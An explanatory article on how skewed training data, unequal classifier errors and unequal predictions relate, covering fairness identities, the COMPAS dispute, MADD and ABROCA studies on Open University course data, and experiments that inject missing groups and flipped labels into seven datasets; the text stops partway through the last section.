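# How bias in training data, bias in predictive performance and biased behaviour are related in classifiers

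## The three kinds of bias and the arithmetic that links them

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. For example, it might sort loan applicants into those likely and unlikely to repay, or X-rays into diseased and healthy. Developers usually build one by machine learning. They collect past cases with recorded outcomes, and an algorithm finds the patterns that go with each outcome. Banks, hospitals and courts use classifiers in decisions about people, so researchers, journalists and regulators ask whether these classifiers are biased against women, ethnic minorities or other groups.

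The word "biased" covers at least three things here. The training data may misrepresent a group, the classifier may make more mistakes about one group than about another, or it may give the groups different predictions. Skewed data sometimes lead to unequal mistakes, and unequal mistakes to unequal treatment, but not always. Simple arithmetic is enough to determine which combinations are possible, without any experiments.

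### Terms

The simplest classifiers predict a yes-or-no answer for each case. The case's label is the recorded answer, positive for yes and negative for no. For a lender, a positive label usually means that the applicant repaid, and for a court it usually means that the defendant offended again, so "positive" does not imply "good". Most classifiers first compute a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance of a positive label, and then predict positive for every score above a threshold. According to the textbook chapter *Classification*, the threshold that minimises mistakes is a probability of one half. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the best threshold changes.

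The sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, defines the groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive, and its positive-prediction rate is the share the classifier predicts to be positive. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier predicts to be positive, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it predicts to be positive.

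Data bias is a skew in the training data. One form is underrepresentation, where a group makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the population. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure it by the fraction of a group's examples that they remove from the training set. Another form is label bias, where the recorded labels are wrong more often for one group, or wrong in a way that disadvantages it. Arrest records are the standard example. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out that American police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly minor drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that minorities will reoffend.

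Selection bias occurs when the way a sample is selected makes it unrepresentative of the population. It can distort base rates even when every label is correct. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) includes a model in which positives from one group are left out of the data more often than negatives. If a group of 50 positives and 50 negatives loses half its positives, its base rate in the data falls from one half to one third.

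The remaining form is harder to call an error. Labels may correlate with group membership in the data because they do in the world. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls this historical bias and gives the example of chief executives. In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and a perfectly accurate dataset would show the same share. The common measure of this skew is the base-rate gap, the difference between two groups' base rates.

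A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, from which the sensitive attribute can be predicted. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict the group from the other features. Because of proxies, deleting the sensitive attribute often achieves little. One visit to a website that slightly more women than men use is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history is strong evidence.

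Performance bias is a difference between groups in how often, or in what way, the classifier is wrong. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, note that people often mean this when they call a model biased. A common measure is the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between two groups' true positive rates. The name comes from a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, under which people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Small groups make such gaps look larger than they are. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% for both groups, and an auditor tests it on 25 people from each, the two measured accuracies will differ by about nine percentage points on average from chance alone.

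A classifier shows behaviour bias when its predictions or scores differ between groups, or when it relies on group membership to make them, whether or not the predictions are correct. The usual measure is the gap between the groups' positive-prediction rates. Researchers call a gap of zero demographic parity or statistical parity.

It is important to define data bias separately from performance bias. Ceccon and colleagues use a definition from an ISO standard, under which data biases are properties that, if not addressed, make a system perform better or worse for different groups. Data bias then leads to performance bias by definition, so no study could find a counterexample. If data bias is defined as a property of the data alone, researchers can test whether it leads to performance bias.

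### The identity

Take everyone in a group whose label is positive. Remove the people whom the classifier misses, which are its false negatives, and add the people whom it wrongly flags, its false positives. The result is exactly the set of people whom the classifier predicts to be positive. Dividing by the size of the group gives

positive-prediction rate = base rate + false positives − false negatives,

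with both kinds of error counted as shares of the whole group. The difference between them, false positives minus false negatives, is the group's net over-prediction. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

behaviour gap = base-rate gap + gap in net over-prediction.

This identity holds for every yes-or-no classifier on every dataset because it follows from the definitions. The true and false positive rates cannot be inserted into it directly, because they are shares of the positives and of the negatives, while the identity uses shares of the whole group. If the base rate is p, the share of the group that are false positives is (1 − p) × the false positive rate, and the share that are false negatives is p × (1 − the true positive rate). Two groups with the same true and false positive rates but different base rates therefore have different net over-prediction, unless the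 classifier makes no errors.

The identity has no term for the training data. Its base rates are those of the test data, so a skew in the training data can change the behaviour gap there only by changing the classifier's errors. It takes experiments to measure how much a missing group or a set of wrong labels changes those errors.

If the classifier makes no errors, the last term is zero, and the gap in its predictions equals the gap in the labels. Hardt and colleagues make the same point in terms of fairness criteria. A perfect predictor always has equal true and false positive rates across groups, which they call equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity whenever the labels are correlated with group membership. They think such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", but that judgement depends on the labels being right.

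When a classifier makes errors, its behaviour gap can differ from the base-rate gap, but only slightly if the error rates are low. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that a group's positive-prediction rate can differ from its base rate by at most its error rate. This also follows from the identity, because net error cannot exceed total error. For two groups, the behaviour gap can therefore differ from the base-rate gap by at most the sum of the two error rates. Suppose the base rates differ by 0.20 and the classifier misclassifies 5% of each group. The behaviour gap must then lie between 0.10 and 0.30, so no algorithm with these error rates can bring it to zero. If the classifier misclassifies 26% of each group, the bound allows any gap from −0.32 to 0.72, so it barely constrains the classifier's behaviour.

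Errors can also widen the gap between groups, as they do in real figures for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The base rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool rated 45% of black and 23% of white defendants as high-risk. Among those who did, it failed to flag 28% of black and 48% of white defendants. Putting these rates into the identity gives high-risk ratings for about 59% of black and 34% of white defendants. The base rates account for 12 points of that gap of roughly 24 percentage points. Errors account for the other 12 or so, because the tool over-predicts for black defendants by about 8 points and under-predicts for white defendants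 by about 5. This is an example of bias amplification, in which the link between group and prediction is stronger than the link between group and label.

### Four examples

The examples below use a lender and two groups of applicants, A and B. A positive label means that the applicant repays. Each entry in the table is group A's figure minus group B's.

| Example | Base rate | Net over-prediction | Positive-prediction rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
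|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal error rates | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Equal predictions | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3. Balanced labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 4. Wrong labels, by the records | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Wrong labels, by the truth | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

In example 1, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. The classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so by the usual measures it has no performance bias. It approves 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 of group A and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 of group B. The behaviour gap of 0.12 is smaller than the base-rate gap of 0.20 because group A has more good borrowers to reject by mistake and group B has more bad ones to approve by mistake. Out of every 100 applicants in each group, the classifier wrongly rejects 12 and wrongly approves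 8 in group A, and wrongly rejects 8 and wrongly approves 12 in group B.

Example 2 keeps those base rates and changes the error rates. The true positive rate is 0.7 in group A and 0.8 in group B, and the false positive rate is 0.2 in group A and 0.3 in group B. The classifier approves half of each group and is right about 74% of each, so an auditor who checked only approval rates and accuracy would find no difference between the groups. Yet an applicant who would repay has a 70% chance of a loan in group A and an 80% chance in group B, and an applicant who would default has a 20% chance in group A and a 30% chance in group B. The data are skewed and the error rates are unequal, but the behaviour gap is zero because the difference in error rates exactly offsets the base-rate gap.

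Zhao and Gordon prove that if two groups have equal positive-prediction rates, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. In example 2 the error rates add up to 0.52, far above the minimum of 0.20. A lender that knew who would repay could reach the minimum by rejecting 10 good borrowers in every 100 applicants from group A and approving 10 bad ones in every 100 from group B.

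In example 3, half of each group would repay, so the labels show no base-rate gap. The classifier has true and false positive rates of 0.9 and 0.1 in group A, and 0.7 and 0.3 in group B. It again approves half of each group, because false approvals equal false rejections within each group, with 5 of each per hundred people in group A and 15 of each in group B. The identity includes only the difference between these two kinds of error, so a classifier can be wrong three times as often about one group and still approve both at the same rate. Hardt and colleagues note that a similar situation can arise naturally when there is little or no training data for one group. *Classification* describes a version with a human decision-maker, in which a company hires at the same rate from two groups but selects carefully in only one of them. The carelessly chosen recruits then perform worse on average,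 and their group acquires a poor track record.

In Example 4, some of the labels are wrong. Half of each group would repay, but a fifth of group B's good borrowers are recorded as defaulters, so the group's recorded base rate is 0.4. A model that reproduces the records approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B. It has no errors when tested against those records, and the behaviour gap seems to reflect a real difference between the groups. In fact, the model rejects a fifth of group B's good borrowers and none of group A's. The behaviour gap is 0.10 in both cases, but in the identity it falls under base rates if the recorded labels are used and under errors if the true ones are. An auditor cannot tell from the records alone which is correct.

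The example assumes that the model can identify the good borrowers whose records are wrong, as it might if they all lived in one district. *Recovering from Biased Data* models label bias differently, as a fixed chance that any positive in the affected group gets a negative label. If a fifth of good borrowers' labels in group B flip at random, each good borrower still has an 80% chance of a positive record. A model that can pick out good borrowers, with a threshold of one half, would continue to approve all of them, and the behaviour gap would disappear. If more than half the labels flipped, the same model would approve none. The behaviour gap therefore depends on the size of the label error, whether the errors follow a pattern, and where the threshold lies.

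### Why fairness criteria conflict

Researchers have turned each of these gaps into a criterion of fairness, and much of the field's argument comes from the discovery that the criteria exclude one another. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a compact derivation. It starts from a rearrangement of the identity, which for a yes-or-no classifier reads

behaviour gap = p × (gap in true positive rates) + (1 − p) × (gap in false positive rates) + (base-rate gap) × (signal),

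where p is group A's base rate, and the signal is group B's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The signal measures how well the classifier separates positives from negatives. In example 1 the first two terms are zero and the third is 0.20 × 0.6, which gives the 0.12 found above. In example 2 the terms are −0.06, −0.04 and 0.10, which sum to zero.

If a classifier satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, parity sets the left side of the equation to zero and equalized odds removes the first two terms on the right, so the base-rate gap times the signal must equal zero. If the base rates differ, the signal must be zero, which means the classifier approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. A coin toss satisfies both criteria, as does a rule that approves everybody. The equation also shows that behaviour still depends on the labels when the classifier makes errors.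 With equal error rates across groups and a fixed signal, doubling the base-rate gap doubles the behaviour gap.

Another criterion, sufficiency, requires a given score or prediction to carry the same chance of a positive label in both groups. Calibration is a stricter version, in which a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance. Example 1 has equal error rates but fails the sufficiency test, because 86% of approved applicants in group A repay, compared with 73% in group B. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates are unequal, no score satisfies both parity and sufficiency. If a score means the same thing in both groups, its average in each group must match that group's base rate, whereas parity requires the two averages to be equal. They also prove that only a perfect score satisfies both equalized odds and sufficiency.

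That last conflict was behind the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased because its false positive rates were unequal, and the developer, Northpointe, replied that its scores were calibrated. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova showed that with base rates of 51% and 39%, and high-risk ratings that are equally reliable for both groups, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores and showed that even coming close to meeting all the criteria requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, find that when the features reveal the group, a designer can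 give up a little of one criterion for a little more of the other.

### Gaps and discrimination

An imperfect classifier must fail some fairness criterion whenever base rates differ, so a gap alone cannot show that anyone has done wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this argument most strongly to error rates. Suppose a lender has 60 applicants in each of two groups, gives each applicant an accurate repayment score of either 0.9 or 0.3, and approves everyone above 0.5. Group A has 30 applicants at each score, while group B has 10 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.3. The lender then approves 27 of group A's 36 good borrowers, or 75%, but only 9 of group B's 24, or 37.5%. People with the same risk get the same decision, yet the equal-opportunity gap is 37.5 percentage points. To close it, the lender would have to treat people of equal risk differently.

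Even relying on the sensitive attribute can be defensible. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women for this reason.

Gaps are still informative, because the lender's defence assumes that the scores are accurate, and example 4 shows how a test on biased records could wrongly support that assumption. *Classification* points out that all these measures depend only on the joint statistics of groups, labels and predictions. The same difference in acceptance rates could come from a spiteful decision-maker or from an inequality that arose long before anyone applied.

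American disparate-impact law, which covers areas such as employment and housing, similarly forbids unjustified disparities, whatever the motive. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an employer's requirement of a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement shut out most black employees and had little to do with job performance. The same disparity would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary for the work.

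## Course-pass predictions: all three kinds of bias measured on the same models

In *Is Your Model “MADD”?* (2023), Verger, Lallé and colleagues measured skews in the data, unequal errors and unequal predictions for models that predict whether a student will pass an online course. They found no direct relationship between the skews and either of the other two biases. They also found models that performed about equally well for two groups but gave the groups very different scores.

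### The students and the models

The data came from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal (2017), in *Open University Learning Analytics dataset*, published records of seven of its courses from 2013 and 2014. The dataset, known as OULAD, covers 32,593 course registrations by 28,785 students. It includes each student's sex, age band, region, earlier education, declared disability, final result, home-area deprivation and daily click counts in the online learning environment. It is a standard dataset for research on educational prediction, and 2026 experiments with unbiased test labels also use it.

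The sample is skewed in several ways. Kuzilek and colleagues chose only courses that a significant number of students fail. To protect privacy, they also required at least five students to share any combination of traits such as sex, age band, region and disability. Their software met this requirement mostly by deleting unusual records, and about 15% of the records were lost, so students with rare combinations of traits are probably missing more often than others. Verger and colleagues then dropped everyone who had withdrawn, which was 24% of the records, so their models predict success among students who stayed to the end.

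They studied two courses and three sensitive attributes: gender, disability and poverty, which they defined by how deprived a student's area was. Course BBB, in social science, was 88% women, and course FFF, in science and technology, was 82% men. About 9% of students in BBB and 8% in FFF declared a disability. Students were split fairly evenly by poverty, at 42% to 58% in BBB and 47% to 53% in FFF. They chose these courses because gender was more closely associated with the other variables there than in the other five courses.

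They trained four common classifiers on each course:

- Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.
- K-nearest neighbours finds the most similar past students and reports the share of them who passed.
- A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions.
- Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each feature as though the features were independent.

All four models received the sensitive attributes as inputs, along with age, earlier education, previous attempts, credits studied and total clicks. Naive Bayes was right 62% of the time, worse than the 70% achieved by predicting that everybody passes. The other three beat that baseline, and the decision tree reached 93%.

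### ABROCA and MADD

Verger and colleagues measured performance bias with ABROCA, the Absolute Between-ROC Area, which Gardner, Brooks and Baker introduced in 2019. It is based on the ROC curve, which shows how well a set of scores separates positives from negatives. To draw the curve for one group, an analyst lowers the threshold from 1 to 0. Each threshold gives one point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the classifier predicts that everyone will fail, and ends at the top right, where it predicts that everyone will pass. If every student who passed has a higher score than every student who failed, the curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. If the scores carry no information about who passed, the curve is a diagonal line.

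The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random student who passed has a higher score than a random student who failed. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx,

where x is a false positive rate and ROC_A(x) is group A's true positive rate at that point. Subtracting one AUC from the other would be simpler, but if the curves cross, a stretch where group A does better can cancel one where group B does better. The absolute value prevents this.

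For behaviour bias the researchers designed a new measure, MADD, the Model Absolute Density Distance. It does not use the students' results at all. The analyst divides the scale of scores into bins, each 0.01 wide in the 2023 study, and finds the share of each group that falls into each bin. MADD is the sum of the absolute differences:

MADD = Σ |share of group A in bin k − share of group B in bin k|.

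MADD is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution of scores and 2 if they have no bin in common. Half of MADD is the share of one group whose scores would have to change to match the other group's distribution. This half is also an upper limit on the gap in positive-prediction rates at any threshold that falls between two bins. With a MADD of 0.5, for example, the predicted pass rates at such a threshold can differ by at most 25 percentage points.

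ABROCA and MADD can differ widely. Suppose half the students in each of two groups pass. The classifier gives a score of 0.9 to those who pass and 0.6 to those who fail in group A, and 0.4 and 0.1 in group B. The ranking within each group is perfect, so both ROC curves follow the left and top edges, and ABROCA is 0. The two groups' scores share no bin, so MADD is 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts that everyone in group A will pass and everyone in group B will fail.

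This classifier does have performance bias. At the threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, so the equal-opportunity gap is as large as it can be. The false positive rates are also 1 and 0. ABROCA doesn't reflect these gaps because it compares the groups at equal false positive rates, which here correspond to different thresholds. A user who set the threshold at 0.75 for group A and 0.25 for group B would make no mistakes. Accuracy doesn't reflect the gaps either, since the classifier classifies half of each group correctly. Part of the divergence between performance and behaviour in this example therefore comes from the choice of performance measure. The base rates are equal, so by the identity the whole behaviour gap consists of errors.

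MADD can also be 0 when ABROCA is 1, its maximum. This happens if group A's passing students score 0.9 and its failing students 0.1, while group B's passing students score 0.1 and its failing students 0.9. The two groups then have identical score distributions, but the classifier ranks group A perfectly and group B exactly backwards.

Something close to the first example occurs in real data. Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, trained six classifiers to predict whether American law students of different races would pass the bar exam. Naive Bayes had the lowest ABROCA, at 0.03, but its predicted pass rates for white and non-white students differed by 53 percentage points and its true positive rates by 47. A support vector machine had the highest ABROCA, at 0.08, but both of its gaps were below one point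 because it predicted a pass for nearly everyone, in a dataset where eight students pass for each one who fails.

### The results

The table gives both measures for each course, model and attribute in the study by Verger and colleagues.

| Course and model | Gender, MADD | Gender, ABROCA | Poverty, MADD | Poverty, ABROCA | Disability, MADD | Disability, ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB, logistic regression | 1.72 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.57 | 0.03 |
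| BBB, nearest neighbours | 1.13 | 0.08 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| BBB, decision tree | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| BBB, naive Bayes | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| FFF, logistic regression | 1.18 | 0.04 | 1.06 | 0.03 | 1.12 | 0.03 |
| FFF, nearest neighbours | 1.06 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| FFF, decision tree | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
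| FFF, naive Bayes | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The researchers conclude that fair performance does not guarantee fair behaviour, based on rows like the first. In course BBB, logistic regression has the highest MADD on every attribute and the lowest average ABROCA. For poverty, its score distributions for the two groups overlap by less than 8%, yet its ABROCA is only 0.03. The decision tree has the same ABROCA for poverty and less than half the MADD. Across the twelve combinations of model and attribute, the correlation between MADD and ABROCA is −0.37 in BBB and +0.31 in FFF, but with so few points, either could easily be due to chance.

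Logistic regression can combine a high MADD with a low ABROCA because its weight for poverty adds the same amount to the log-odds of a pass for every student in one group. This shifts the group's whole distribution of predictions up or down, which raises MADD. It does not change the order of students within the group, so the group's ROC curve stays the same. With the other weights fixed, a larger weight on the sensitive attribute can push MADD towards 2 without affecting ABROCA.

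The researchers also conclude that models trained on the same data behave differently. The table supports this, since MADD for disability in BBB ranges from 0.65 to 1.57. The models also differ in which attribute separates their scores most. In both courses, disability is the attribute with the highest MADD for naive Bayes and the lowest for nearest neighbours and the decision tree. The researchers distinguish "unequal treatment", where one group's scores are lower on average, from "stereotypical judgement", where a model gives many members of a group the same score. In FFF, every model except naive Bayes gave women lower scores than men on average.

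It is harder to say which model treats the groups most equally. Verger and colleagues favour the decision tree, but a tree has only a few possible scores, and both groups share them, which tends to keep MADD low. If a tree gave only scores of 0 and 1, a MADD of 0.85 would mean that the predicted pass rates differed by 42.5 percentage points. A logistic regression could have a MADD of 1.85 because it scored one group around 0.6 and the other around 0.8, and still predict that everyone passes.

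In BBB, poverty had the highest average MADD, at 1.18, and gender the lowest, at 1.02, even though poverty was the most evenly split attribute in the data. The researchers had expected the most unevenly split attributes, disability and gender, to show the most unequal scores. The FFF averages fitted that expectation better, at 0.89 for gender, 0.84 for disability and 0.78 for poverty. ABROCA averaged 0.04 or 0.05 for every attribute in both courses, whereas in the 2019 work by Gardner and colleagues on dropout from open online courses, it was related to gender imbalance.

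Two courses and three attributes give only six combinations, too few to establish that a relationship is absent. The researchers also compared different attributes instead of varying the amount of bias in one, and gender, poverty and disability differ in many ways besides group size. A small group is also not necessarily underrepresented. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) reports that 9.8% of the students it kept from all seven OULAD courses had declared a disability, only slightly more than the 8.8% in BBB, so BBB has few disabled students mainly because the whole dataset has few. Group size does not appear in the identity either, so there was no strong reason to expect a group to receive different scores just because it is small. A small group size can plausibly raise the error rate, but the study had limited power to detect that.

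### Chance, group size and bin width

According to the follow-up paper, the test sets contained 1,590 students in BBB and 1,422 in FFF. If the proportions were the same as in the whole courses, only about 140 and 118 students had a disability. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated test sets in which a classifier works equally well for two groups of equal size. The true ABROCA was 0, but the median measured value was 0.08 with 100 students, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. Random variation makes the two groups' ROC curves diverge, and because ABROCA cannot be negative, the deviations do not cancel out. The inflation was worse when the groups were unequal in size. Two thirds of the ABROCA values in the table above are 0.04 or less, so many could be noise, and differences between them are weak evidence of which attribute or model is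 fairer.

The study could also have missed real gaps. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) estimated the power of a significance test on ABROCA, meaning how often it detects a true difference. With 1,000 test cases in balanced groups, power reached the usual target of 80% only for AUC differences of 0.1 or more. When one group made up 90% of the sample, power remained low even with 2,000 cases. A moderate loss of accuracy for disabled students could therefore go unnoticed in either course.

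MADD has a similar problem. If scores are spread evenly over 100 bins, each bin holds only one or two of the 140 disabled students, so their histogram is uneven even if the model scores them no differently from other students. Comparing them with about 1,450 other students would then give an average MADD of roughly 0.7 by chance alone, or about 0.2 with ten bins. The problem is smaller for decision trees and nearest neighbours, whose scores fall into a few well-filled bins.

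A 2024 follow-up, *Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric*, examined the choice of bins. The researchers proved that the best bin width shrinks as the groups grow, and wrote an algorithm that searches for a range of widths over which MADD is stable. When they recalculated the 2023 results with this algorithm, seven of the twelve values for BBB and six of the twelve for FFF did not change. The others changed by an average of 1.3% for BBB and 3.5% for FFF. The 2023 study had also found that bin widths up to 0.1 made little difference. If noise or tiny differences in score had produced the large values for logistic regression, wider bins should have reduced them sharply, so those values probably reflect real separation between the groups. The smaller differences between attributes, such as 1.18 against 1.13, are much less certain.

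### Real differences in results

Like other measures of behaviour bias, MADD will be above 0 for an accurate model if one group actually passes more often, so it cannot show whether different scores are justified. *Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric* acknowledges this and describes MADD as a measure for cases where the recorded outcomes may reflect hidden historical bias. Where different distributions are acceptable, the paper recommends measures that take the outcomes into account. The published tables for BBB and FFF do not give pass rates by group, so readers cannot tell how much of each MADD value reflects real differences in results.

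*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), another study of OULAD, allows a rough comparison. The researchers trained four neural networks to predict whether a student would score at least 70 on the next assessment, tested the networks on 3,965 students, and checked each ABROCA value against 200 random reshufflings of the group labels. The base rate was 69% for women and 72% for men, and the networks' positive-prediction rates differed by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points, which is close to the base-rate gap. On data from Eedi, a mathematics platform for schools, the behaviour gap was larger than the base-rate gap. Pupils eligible for free school meals or similar support answered 53% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for other pupils, while the positive-prediction rates differed by about 11 points. By the identity, errors account for the remaining 4 points or so.

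The same study gives better evidence than the 2023 one that performance bias need not follow skews in the data. On OULAD, ABROCA for gender was between 0.015 and 0.019, and for three of the four networks it remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. ABROCA for deprivation was at most 0.005, no more than chance would produce, even though base rates differed more by deprivation than by gender (65% for students with a low deprivation index and 71% for those in the middle). The networks also showed no detectable gap for disability, but only 327 test students were disabled.

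Verger and colleagues may have swapped their labels for more and less deprived areas. They report that three of their four models gave lower scores to students from less deprived areas in BBB. However, they coded low percentages in the English index of deprivation as less deprived, although these mark the most deprived areas. Dang and colleagues found that good marks became more common as the index rose, from 65% in the low band to 75% in the high one, which also raises doubt about the labels. A swap would not change any value of MADD or ABROCA, since neither depends on which group comes first, but it would reverse the conclusion about who received the lower scores.

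### What happens when researchers intervene

The comparisons so far are between attributes and models that differ in many ways. Changing one thing and seeing which biases change with it is more informative.

*Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric* includes an intervention on the scores themselves. The method moves each group's distribution part of the way towards the distribution for all students:

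new distribution = (1 − λ) × group's distribution + λ × overall distribution,

where λ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which makes the groups identical. Within a group, students keep their order. The researchers applied this to predictions for BBB, with poverty as the sensitive attribute, and MADD fell from 0.86 to 0.32 at its lowest, or by 63%. The share of wrong predictions barely changed, from 33.2% to 33.6%. Because the method preserves the order within each group, it also leaves each ROC curve essentially unchanged, and therefore ABROCA too. Behaviour bias can thus fall by more than half while performance bias, measured this way, stays the same. In theory MADD should approach 0 as λ approaches 1. The validation set had only about 700 students, and the remaining 0.32 gives an idea of how much of a MADD value can come from a small sample.

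Dang and colleagues weighted the training examples to remove the correlation between group and label, so that, for instance, good results made up the same share of the weighted data for men as for women. Wherever this preserved accuracy, ABROCA stayed essentially the same. In these networks, the performance bias did not come from that skew in the data, or at least did not disappear with it.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, Kim and Kim (2025) changed the features instead, again for course BBB and with disability as the sensitive attribute. Their full model used disability as an input, and their "unaware" model left it out. Their third model aimed at counterfactual fairness, which means that a student would get the same prediction if they belonged to the other group and everything not caused by group membership stayed the same. This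 model left out disability, and also earlier education because an algorithm for estimating causal links had found that disability affects it.

| Model | MADD | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.587 | 0.102 |
| Without disability | 0.319 | 0.022 |
| Without disability and earlier education | 0.276 | 0.018 |

Here, leaving out disability reduced both biases, MADD by 46% and ABROCA by 79%, and barely reduced predictive power. The AUC of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fell from 0.72 to 0.71. Leaving out earlier education as well reduced it to 0.65, with little further gain in fairness.

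This result is consistent with the logistic regression example, where the weight on the sensitive attribute affects only MADD, because more flexible models can use disability to rank disabled students by different rules from other students. With few disabled students to learn from, those rules may be poor, and removing the attribute forces the model to use rules learned from the whole class. That would reduce both biases, although some of the fall in ABROCA could be chance because the group is so small. The remaining MADD of 0.319 may come from proxies such as earlier education, from real differences in results, or from noise. Kim and Kim also found that the full and unaware models predicted slightly higher chances of passing for disabled students, so the behaviour bias here favoured them.

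## Seven datasets with bias added on purpose: missing groups, flipped labels and proxies

The course data could not show which skew caused which gap. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the skews themselves. In seven datasets, they removed members of one group from the training data or gave them wrong labels, then measured what changed. Removing members usually made little difference to the gap in errors between groups. Wrong labels often widened it a lot, but mainly when the other features predicted who belonged to the group.

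### The datasets and the procedure

Five of the datasets are tables of records. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers used it twice, first to compare women with men and then to compare unmarried people with married people, so the seven datasets give eight cases. Compas holds ProPublica's records of defendants, and a positive label means the defendant did not reoffend. Crime describes American communities, divided by race, and a positive label means a low rate of violent crime. Folktables comes from a more recent census survey and records whether people have a job. German contains bank loans, with applicants aged 25 or under as the group of interest.

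The other two datasets contain medical images. NIH has chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for fourteen conditions, and the comparison is between women and men. Fitzpatrick17k has about 16,600 photographs of skin conditions. The model has to identify the tumours, and the comparison is between people with very dark skin and everyone else.

In each dataset, the historically disadvantaged group also has the lower base rate. The difference is tiny for women in NIH and very large in Crime, where 73% of the white communities but only 18% of the others have a positive label. A positive prediction generally helps the person, by bringing a loan, medical attention or a lighter penalty. The researchers therefore focused on the equal-opportunity gap, calculated as the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

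The researchers split each dataset at random into training, validation and test parts, and added bias only to the first two. They repeated every experiment ten times. The models never received the sensitive attribute as an input. The main results come from logistic regression for the tabular datasets and neural networks for the image datasets.

To create underrepresentation, the researchers deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training examples. To create label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive training labels to negative and left its negative labels unchanged. They measured proxy strength as the AUC of a classifier that predicts the group from the other features. An AUC of 0.5 means the features don't help predict group membership, and an AUC of 1 means they predict it perfectly.

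The table shows the proxy strength in each case and the average equal-opportunity gap after each change.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | No change | Group removed | A fifth of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Compas, black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
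| Crime, non-white communities | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German, applicants aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, very dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

### Removing a group

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group changed no gap in the main results by more than 0.03. Removing the whole group increased the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two cases, women in Adult and women in NIH.

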